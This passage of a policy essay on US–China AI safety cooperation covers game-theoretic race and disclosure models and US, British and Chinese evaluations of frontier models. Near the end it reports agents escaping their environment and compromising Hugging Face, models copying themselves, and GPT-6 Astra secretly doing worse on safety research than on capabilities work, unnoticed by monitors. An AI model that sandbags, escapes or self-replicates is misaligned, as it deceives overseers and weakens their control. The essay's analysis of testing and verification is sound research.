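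China's official texts overlap with Western ones mainly where the Chinese texts have little legal force. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version came out in September 2025, mentions the risk of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework is guidance, whereas China's compulsory pre-launch test mostly concerns unacceptable content. A shared test of dangerous capabilities would therefore not affect Beijing's content rules, which might make it easier for Beijing to accept.

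### Can one measurement serve different rules?

Chemical safety gives some reason to think that governments can share evaluation methods while disagreeing about standards. Since 1981, OECD members have accepted one another's safety data on chemicals, provided the tests followed agreed guidelines and good laboratory practice. Brazil, India and South Africa, which are not OECD members, have also joined the system. Companies avoid repeating expensive tests, and each government still makes its own decisions, so one can ban a pesticide that another allows on the basis of the same study.

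AI is a harder case, because the choices inside a test can decide the result. Suppose an agent succeeds at a hacking task one time in ten. A tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10 per cent. A tester who allows ten attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will report:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent

This assumes that the attempts are independent, but the two honest testers' results would still differ widely if the attempts were only partly independent. If a law restricted any model that solved such tasks more than half the time, the engineers who chose the number of attempts would decide whether the law applied. This is the best argument that whoever defines the measurement has already shaped the rules.

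Better reporting can also reduce this problem. If an institute published the success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts, Washington, Brussels and Beijing could each set their own threshold, which a single pass mark would prevent. Rivals would therefore do better to agree on how to run and record a test, and let each government decide what counts as a pass. The International Network's guidance already tends toward this approach, and the World Internet Conference has a similar aim in asking for "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence".

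The choice of which subjects to test is harder to make neutral. If the common tests covered only biology and cyberattacks, developers would put most of their effort into those, and any government worried about manipulation would have to pay for its own tests. Governments' rules would still formally differ, but companies would know much more about some dangers than others. The list of subjects therefore deserves more bargaining than the technical details.

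SC 42 would be a natural place to try this, since Americans, Europeans and Chinese already vote there. Britain or the United States could propose the Network's guidance as the basis for a standard, and Chinese engineers could comment on it and demand changes without joining the Network. Once ISO and IEC had published the standard, any government could cite it in law, including governments whose rules American companies would prefer not to follow.

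## Does sharing safety findings slow a race or speed it up?

If Chinese and American institutes agreed on a test, they would still have to decide whether to tell each other what they found. A warning that a new model can hack into power stations gives everyone time to secure them. It also reveals that somebody has built such a model, and a competitor that thought it was equally advanced may respond by working faster.

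There is little data on whether sharing safety findings does more to slow a race or speed it up, so most of the evidence comes from formal models. The modeller specifies what each player can do, knows and wants, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player could gain by changing only its own. The numbers in these models, as in Gan's model of safety audits, mostly illustrate how a mechanism works.

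### Why knowing a rival's ability can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

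Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases that differ only in what the teams know. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Winner's level of safety | Average risk of disaster |
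|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead in capability, up to 1 | 42% |

Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. If each knows both capabilities, the second team could beat a leader at that level by setting its own safety just below 0.45, and a 45 per cent chance of success is better than losing. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could overtake it only by taking no precautions at all. This raises the risk of disaster to 70 per cent.

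The same knowledge helps when the teams are far apart. A second team with a capability of only 0.3 could not catch up, so the leader could take full precautions. At these settings, though, the extra danger in close races outweighs the safety gained in lopsided ones.

The result depends on enmity. With e and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when everyone's capability is public and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own. Lower enmity also makes every case safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study developers that pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. If they pledged half, and valued those causes as highly as their own profits, enmity would fall by half. In the close race above, the leader's safety level would then double to 0.6.

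The case in which teams don't know even their own capability is the safest, but it is hard to apply today. Armstrong and colleagues justified it in 2013 by pointing out that nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Frontier developers now have a fair idea of their own capability, so it is more useful to compare the case in which teams know only their own capability with the case in which they also know their rivals'.

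### How much luck there is

In that model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck and make the players states that are developing a dangerous military technology. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance, which is its capability minus its safety:

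chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.3 gives a state a 57 per cent chance if m is 1, but a 99.8 per cent chance if m is 20. When m is low, luck matters a lot and a state gains little by cutting its precautions, so learning that a rival is close provokes less recklessness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. A state that doesn't know its rival's capabilities may overestimate them and rush for no reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

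Nobody has measured how decisive the race between the United States and China is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. Training a larger model by known methods looks like the first case, which would put AI nearer the range where openness about capabilities is dangerous.

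### Hidden progress and the temptation to cheat

The players in these models choose once and cannot react. Real developers watch one another for years and can use what they learn to respond. If one sees a rival slow down, it can slow down too.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) try to explain why rivals might not pause even if they all want to. In their model, two firms advance a technology that might at any moment cause a disaster and end both firms' profits. Each firm can stop, but once it stops, it cannot start again.

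If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will notice and follow. If the news travels slowly enough, the firms may never stop, in which case disaster is certain. Never stopping is the only outcome when each firm strongly suspects that its rival would keep going regardless.

However, faster monitoring does not always help. Each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped. When trust is moderate, quicker detection reduces the downside of waiting, which can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms would have stopped immediately. That equilibrium returns only if detection becomes faster still.

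A second model, from Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets two firms change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. A firm that holds its AI level with safety research is "pacing". Profits grow at rate α with a firm's own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. What the firms do depends on how the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens a racing firm, compares with two cutoffs:

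- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain pacing.
- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to g = 0.8, they would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45 would then support pacing, whereas before it led only to racing. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, which favours sharing safety methods.

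Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its newest models for a period L before deploying them, it can race unseen and build a lead of L × (1 − g). With a six-month delay and g = 0.5, the hidden lead is three months of work at top speed. In part of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. An outside evaluator who works inside the company, such as someone from METR, could shorten the delay. But the parameters used here are illustrative, so a negotiator can't use them to work out how many months of secrecy an agreement could withstand.

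Much of the difference from Armstrong and colleagues' result comes from whether players can respond to each other's moves. Players who choose only once have a reason to cut corners when they learn that a rival is close. If they can respond, the same knowledge lets each punish the other for speeding up, which makes speeding up less attractive.

Gan considers what would happen if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. In the baseline example, a common rule would lengthen the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. Complete openness would slow laboratories to the same pace, but the White House Accord's audits would not. In practice, though, laboratories publish late and only in part, and Gan notes that their findings also reach foreign rivals.

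### A warning that is also news of progress

In all these models, either nature or a rule decides what a player learns about its rival. Haotian Ding, an economist at Renmin University of China, puts *The simple game theory of AI race*, a 2026 working paper by Biais, Landier and Vives, in the same group. But in Ding's own model, presented in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), the laboratory that has found a danger chooses whether to tell anyone.

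The paper opens with Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and helped defenders repair their systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A competitor can learn from such an announcement that it has fallen behind. Ding also cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

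In the model, one laboratory has verified evidence that its AI is dangerous. It can stay silent or publish a warning, which leads defenders to take precautions. A rival then either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, for example by bringing forward a training run. The warning proves the danger but doesn't reveal how advanced the sender is, so the rival has to guess. Six quantities matter:

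- q is the chance that a laboratory with such a finding is advanced, meaning that it has reached a milestone at which a rival could still profitably catch up.
- u is how confident the rival must be that the sender is advanced before accelerating is worthwhile.
- b is the reward for reporting, which includes the sender's own benefit from a lower risk of accidents.
- K_H is what an advanced laboratory loses if the rival accelerates.
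- K_L is what a less advanced laboratory loses, which is a smaller amount.
- C is the highest possible cost of reporting. Each finding has a cost somewhere between 0 and C, for work such as checking the evidence and removing dangerous details.

In an example with q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1, C = 4 and b = 1.4, suppose first that the rival never reacted to warnings. Advanced and less advanced laboratories would then report equally often, and 60 per cent of warnings would come from advanced ones. This exceeds the 40 per cent threshold above which the rival would want to accelerate. But if the rival always accelerated after a warning, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by reporting and gain at most 1.4, so it would stay silent. Only less advanced laboratories would issue warnings, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

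The equilibrium lies in between, with the rival accelerating after some warnings. Ding's formula for the reward at which it would accelerate after every one is:

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) ÷ (q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) ÷ 0.2 = 2.8

Below b†, the chance of acceleration after a warning is b ÷ b†, here 1.4 ÷ 2.8 = 50 per cent. A laboratory reports when the reward covers both its reporting cost and its expected loss from being chased:

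advanced laboratories: (1.4 − 2 × 0.5) ÷ 4 = 10 per cent of findings

less advanced laboratories: (1.4 − 1 × 0.5) ÷ 4 = 22.5 per cent of findings

Now suppose a government raises the reward to 1.96. Advanced laboratories report 14 per cent of their findings and the others 31.5 per cent, so the number of warnings rises by 40 per cent. But the rival now accelerates after 70 per cent of warnings, and the total number of accelerations nearly doubles. (With C = 4, the formulas hold only for rewards below 2, so the example stops short of the threshold.)

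In both cases, the rival believes there is a 40 per cent chance that the sender is advanced. If that estimate were higher, the rival would accelerate every time, which would stop advanced laboratories from issuing warnings. If it were lower, the rival would not accelerate at all. An official who checked only the number and technical content of the warnings would think the higher reward had worked well.

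### What a confidential channel adds

Ding then lets the laboratory report confidentially to defenders, without the rival finding out. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so its reward is slightly smaller, say 1.2 instead of 1.4. The table shows results for 1,000 dangerous findings, 600 of them at advanced laboratories.

| Arrangement | Public warnings | Confidential reports | Times the rival accelerates |
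|---|---|---|---|
| Public only, reward 1.4 | 150 | None | 75 |
| Public only, reward 1.96 | 210 | None | 147 |
| Public at 1.4, confidential at 1.2 | 217 | 93 | 22 |

When laboratories can report dangers either publicly or confidentially, the rival accelerates after only 10 per cent of public warnings. If it did so more often, every advanced laboratory would switch to confidential reports, and public warnings would come only from laboratories with no lead worth contesting. Defenders also learn of about twice as many dangers when both channels are open.

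This is the paper's most useful result for policymakers, because the confidential channel brings out more findings while slowing the race. It also makes rewards safer. If both channels pay the same bonus, raising it does not increase the rate at which the rival accelerates, because that rate depends on the difference between the channels.

### When a voluntary warning must reduce risk

Suppose a laboratory's only benefit from publishing a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. The laboratory pays for the report, and a rival may speed up to catch up with it. It will therefore publish only if it expects the defenders' precautions to remove more risk than the rival's acceleration adds. Ding proves that in this case voluntary warnings lower the expected risk of an accident, even though some of them speed up the rival.

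Outside rewards remove that guarantee, because a laboratory may then publish for money or publicity. In Ding's illustration, a warning cuts the chance of an accident by three percentage points, and acceleration by the rival adds four. With these figures, a public warning in the worked example lowers risk by an average of one point when the reward is 1.4, but by only 0.2 points when it is 1.96. If the rival accelerated after more than three-quarters of warnings, warnings would raise the risk on average.

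A small reward can still be worthwhile because a laboratory considers only its own losses and would otherwise give too few warnings. With these numbers, a reward of 1.05 minimises total risk. Whether a laboratory should receive any reward on top of its own benefit depends on how much it would lose in an accident.

### When the players are states

The confidential channel is the hardest part of Ding's model to apply to states, because the model assumes that the defenders and the rival are different people. If an American laboratory finds a flaw that threatens Chinese hospitals, the people who can protect them are in the rival country. The US–China incident channel would keep a warning from the public but not from the rival. Washington could get some of the benefit by warning allies and large software companies, which could issue patches that Chinese users would also install. However, a skilled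 engineer can often work out the flaw from the patch.

States also lose more than firms if a rival overtakes them, and Ding's formulas suggest that this larger loss would lead them to report more. Suppose K_H doubles from 2 to 4, with C set at 6 in both cases so that the formulas hold. At a reward of 1.4, the chance of acceleration falls from 50 to 22 per cent, and advanced players report 8.8 per cent of their findings instead of 6.7. The rival has to accelerate less often because the advanced players would otherwise stop reporting. But this requires the rival to reason correctly about who is staying silent. A government that took every warning as proof of an American lead would accelerate far more often.

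States would also have different reasons for reporting than companies do. A state bears more of the harm from an accident, which should make it more willing to warn others. It may also want diplomatic credit, or to frighten others into accepting rules that preserve its lead. These motives work like an outside reward, so the guarantee about shared accidents no longer holds.

Hostility matters in most models with states as players. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version as finding that a wide gap between rivals reduces risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. An American lead over China would therefore not necessarily reduce risk.

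Modellers also disagree about whether news of a danger makes anyone more careful. In Ding's model, confirming the hazard gives the rival more to lose by accelerating. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "cancellation effect", in which the size of a catastrophe that would strike everyone does not affect a player's decision to wait or deploy. In that model, players may rush even when they expect to lose by it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models countries choosing between a complete pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. A central variable is how much the winner gains over the loser. If a government believes that losing means subjugation, a warning about accidents will probably not slow it down.

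### Which assumptions carry the result

In Ding's model, the rival could speed up but chooses not to until it hears a warning. If Chinese and American developers are already going as fast as their chips allow, a warning can't speed them up, and sharing it does less harm than the model implies. The assumption of spare capacity fits best where a developer could quickly move chips from serving customers to research.

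The sender's lead must also be small enough for the rival to close. News of a larger lead would discourage the rival, as in Armstrong and colleagues' lopsided two-team race.

A warning causes acceleration only if q is greater than u, so the kind of finding shared matters. A new ability to discover software flaws is strong evidence that the finder has an advanced model. Rivals can infer little about the finder's progress from a way of tricking a model that anyone can already download, or from a better method for marking test answers. Rival institutes could share findings like these last two with little risk of speeding anyone up.

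Real warnings often reveal more than Ding assumes. Anthropic published test scores with its April announcement, so competitors could see some of the model's abilities directly. In that case, Ding's question about who stays silent is less relevant than Emery-Xu and colleagues' question about how decisive the race is.

Two of the model's simplifications matter less. Ding shows that reporting costs need not be spread evenly between 0 and C. If rivals differ in how costly acceleration is for them, a higher reward raises their belief slightly instead of leaving it fixed, but acceleration still increases. A bigger limitation is that the model has only one round. If the United States and China exchange any warnings, they will exchange many, and a country that exploited the first might not receive another.

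### What data could test it

The most specific prediction is that a rival would accelerate after a larger share of warnings if laboratories had to publish every dangerous finding. Advanced laboratories could no longer stay silent, and in the worked example they would issue 60 per cent of warnings. The rival would then accelerate after every warning, compared with half of them under voluntary reporting. A country's switch from voluntary to compulsory publication would test this, provided that the new law did not also change which tests companies ran.

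Researchers would need to know about findings that companies did not publish. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential records held by a regulator or outside evaluator. Researchers would also need rivals' plans from before each warning, because a training run that began a week after a warning may have been planned months earlier. OpenAI widened access to its cybersecurity programme a week after Anthropic's April announcement. This could be misread as racing, but the programme had existed since February, and giving more defenders access is not the same as racing.

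Even with good records, a researcher would need about 90 warnings under each policy to distinguish reliably between one where acceleration follows 50 per cent of warnings and one where it follows 70 per cent. Developers are unlikely to produce that many comparable warnings soon.

Laboratory experiments are quicker. In each round of the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two players each choose between a safe step of 1, which costs something, and an unsafe step of 1.5, which adds to the risk of a setback. The player who is ahead after a hidden number of rounds wins the prize. The main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human subjects, supports Ding's assumption that a player who learns it is behind will take more risks. An experimenter could add a stage in which one player may publish a warning, vary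 the reward, and ask the other player how far ahead it thinks the sender is. Language models would be poor stand-ins for people because *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that they follow more extreme strategies.

In one recent case, a developer slowed some of its own work after a dangerous finding. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It still released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. To learn whether the disclosure slowed OpenAI's competitors or encouraged them to catch up, a researcher would need to compare their training schedules from before the incident with what they did in the following weeks.

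## Can rivals trust each other's test results without exposing secrets?

The evidence a government needs to verify a rival's test result is often more useful to a competitor than the result itself. Arms control negotiators face the same problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyses it with a formal model, and the paper's transparency–security trade-off applies closely to AI testing.

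### The trade-off in arms control

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Rivals could keep the same balance of power and save much of the money by agreeing to arm less, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state can prove it is keeping a deal by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also learn things they weren't sent to check. A team that searches a military base for banned missiles also finds out how to attack the base.

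Any deal therefore needs monitoring that is likely enough to reveal cheating and that doesn't give the monitoring state too large a military advantage. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the two sides can't make a deal, even one that would leave both better off.

An inequality expresses the first requirement. Suppose each side relies on its own spies and satellites, and cares about the future almost as much as the present. A state then has no reason to cheat if:

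(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the reward for compliance that a caught cheat would lose, G is what a successful cheat would gain, and k is the cost of the programme. If λ = 0.1, S = 1, k = 0.05 and G = 5, spies need a 39 per cent chance of detecting the programme in each period to deter cheating. If G rises to 8, they need 72 per cent. The monitoring state will probably then ask for inspections, which may break the second requirement.

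Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had nothing to hide but expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and this failure contributed to the war in 2003. A state that is complying can still obstruct inspectors, as a cheating state would, because it fears spying.

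The great powers had more success limiting battleships between the world wars, because espionage could reliably confirm, without inspectors, how many each country was building.

Better technology doesn't always ease the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools such as small satellites and AI can help a state both check an agreement and spy, so the added transparency may not be worth the added risk of spying. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the dilemma states face when they want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. The same AI model might summarise hospital records for one customer and plan cyberattacks for another. An inspector who examines its ability to plan cyberattacks will also learn a good deal about a commercial product.

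### What a credible AI test exposes

Suppose a Chinese developer says that its new model can't help anyone attack a power grid, and Washington asks for proof. A convincing answer could expose four things:

- The most thorough tests need the model's weights, because testers may have to retrain the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Anyone who copies the weights has the model.
- Testers have to explain how they drew out the model's full ability, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tests, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.
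- The logs show where the safeguards failed. A realistic test may also contain details of the power grid itself.
- The scores show how far ahead or behind the developer is. They may also point competitors towards research they hadn't thought promising.

Withholding any of these protects a secret but leaves room for doubt. Washington can't rule out hidden abilities without the weights, and without the logs it can't tell whether a good result reflects a safe model or a badly run test. The developer may also prefer to say nothing, for the strategic reasons in Ding's model.

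### Safer subjects for joint work

The risk depends on the kind of work rivals share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask whether a joint project could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal other national secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

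Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research, which covers methods for confirming claims such as how much compute a training run used, to be one of the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Confirming a claim both sides already know about usually teaches neither how to build a better model. The main danger is that one partner builds a weakness into the methods that later lets it fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

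Protocols are also easier. These are written procedures and definitions, such as a common meaning of "AI incident". Two governments reveal little by writing down what both already know, though each may push for wording that favours its own companies.

Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share safely. A shared computing cluster could be used to train harmful models, and a joint test may give a partner's staff privileged access to the model and the systems around it. But the difficulty varies within each area. General testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, reveals little about anyone's models, and a joint test for biased or false answers would be much less sensitive than a joint test of hacking ability.

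These are expert judgements, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues don't try to weigh the benefits of each kind of work. Their result also doesn't show that rivals would accept inspections, since two countries may find it easy to design an inspection method together and still refuse to let each other use it. The research, at least, would not have to wait for governments, because American and Chinese scientists already collaborate more than scientists from any other two countries.

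Even friendly governments hold a good deal back. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts the information held by the British and American institutes into three groups, according to what they should tell the rest of the International Network. (She also worked on the study by Bucknall and colleagues, so the two are not independent.)

She would have the institutes share the first group by default, which contains standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of incidents and lessons about running an institute. They would decide case by case whether to share the second group, which includes detailed test methods, forecasts and the results of tests on models already on sale. They would not share the third group with the whole Network, though they might share it with a particular ally. It includes model weights, access to unreleased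 models, pre-release test results and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

One of Thurnherr's reasons is that developers cooperate with the institutes largely by choice and might stop if their secrets leaked. The other is the risk of helping competing states. But the third group contains the information that would give another government time to prepare for a dangerous model. If she would withhold it from Japan and Kenya, China can hardly expect to receive it. The "best practices" that Treasury Secretary Bessent hopes to exchange with Beijing belong mostly to her first group.

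### American tests of Chinese models

A government can avoid some of the trade-off by testing a rival's model without the developer's cooperation. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can download and run them itself. It then has to persuade others that it tested them fairly.

CAISI's first large evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

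The announcement also quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The scores support the first claim for the models tested, but the second is a policy argument. One of the tests was also political by design. It counted how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, but did not penalize them for repeating misleading American narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese narratives four times as often as the American models did.

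CAISI (2026) gives a fuller account of how it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. This table averages CAISI's scores, in per cent, for V4 Pro and for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models that DeepSeek reported V4 Pro had matched.

| Subject | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
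|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 46 | 32 |
| Software engineering | 69.5 | 59 |
| Natural sciences | 81.5 | 82 |
| Abstract reasoning | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | 93.7 | 96.3 |

Someone who tested only science and mathematics would call the two models equal. CAISI gave all five subjects the same weight and estimated one overall ability for each model, much as an exam board might compare pupils who sat different papers. In this method, the chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

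chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four. But the method assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model, and the table shows otherwise, with V4 Pro ahead in mathematics and well behind in hacking. Evaluators who chose other subjects or weights in equally good faith would get a different number of months.

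To guard against bias, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also used two private sets of questions to reduce the chance that any model had seen them in training. In software engineering, V4 Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 behind on the private one. The gap may be larger on the private test because V4 Pro had seen some of the public questions, or because the two tests measure different skills.

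CAISI wrote the private software test and has not released it. Keeping the questions secret makes the result more convincing to an American official, who trusts CAISI to have written fair ones, but less convincing to a Chinese engineer, who can't read them.

Outside measurements partly agree with CAISI's. CAISI's chart showed the American lead growing, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed to an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that showed a fairly steady lead. The Decoder also suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

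Even if CAISI has an agenda, it has published results favourable to Chinese developers. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1 to 91.8 per cent. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to an American model about six months older, and similar in cybersecurity to one about four months older. GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

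### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

Later that month the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3, before its weights were public. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. One, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that the best American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

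The other test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

The report discloses its limits. The institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate is less certain than those for other models. Kimi K3 failed all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of break-in, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards, which is the right way to measure what a model can do, but ordinary customers can't switch them off.

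The institutes did not name the American models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. A Chinese institute could still repeat the Kimi K3 test on ExploitBench, because the benchmark is public.

Much of the checking so far has come from allies. UK AISI ran its own hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is useful, but Beijing is unlikely to regard Britain as neutral. China appears not to have officially disputed CAISI's numbers, and its public response has concerned other matters. After Americans accused Moonshot of distilling their models to build Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge and said distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026).

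Beijing has reason to suspect the purpose of the tests even if the results are accurate. An essay in Just Security recommends building up evidence about Chinese models while the United States takes "direct action to degrade China’s AI developers". Kimmel notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. A developer has little reason to help the testers if it expects its results to become grounds for sanctions.

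### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers have tested American models too. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University reported that an agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 created a separate running copy of itself in 50 per cent of trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did so in 90 per cent. The result deserves some trust because it made the Chinese model look more dangerous than the American one.

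In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested models from both countries for risks including hacking, deception and self-replication, and found that none crossed the limits it had set for intolerable risk. But these were research projects, and Beijing does not seem to publish regular official tests like CAISI's.

One reason may be that the best American models are closed and their developers restrict Chinese users. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control in September 2025. CAISI can examine the weights of a leading Chinese model soon after its release, but a Chinese institute may be unable to query a leading American model at all. American officials therefore need an exchange less than Chinese officials do, at least while Chinese developers keep publishing their weights.

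### When the model misleads the testers

Honest testers can still get a false result if the model doesn't do its best. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI described how its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, but only about 10 per cent when it was presented as safety research. The drop, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed, was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work.

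OpenAI could find this gap because it ran the same kind of task under two descriptions. A foreign tester with a single score of 10 per cent would have had nothing to compare it with. Even with both versions, the tester would need about 490 independent items under each description for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small, and many tests of dangerous abilities are much shorter.

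A rival that sees only a low score can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it, but retraining can help settle the question. In a 2024 study, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They found that further training on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password. A tester could use the same technique on a suspicious model, but this requires access to the weights or a developer willing to do the retraining. Anyone can try it on an open-weight model, but for a closed model it is among the checks a developer is least likely to allow a rival, even though it is the best check on deception.

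### The argument over perplexity

Rivals could avoid many of these difficulties if one simple number measured a model's capability. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

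A model reads a passage and gives a probability for each token before seeing it. Its loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, and:

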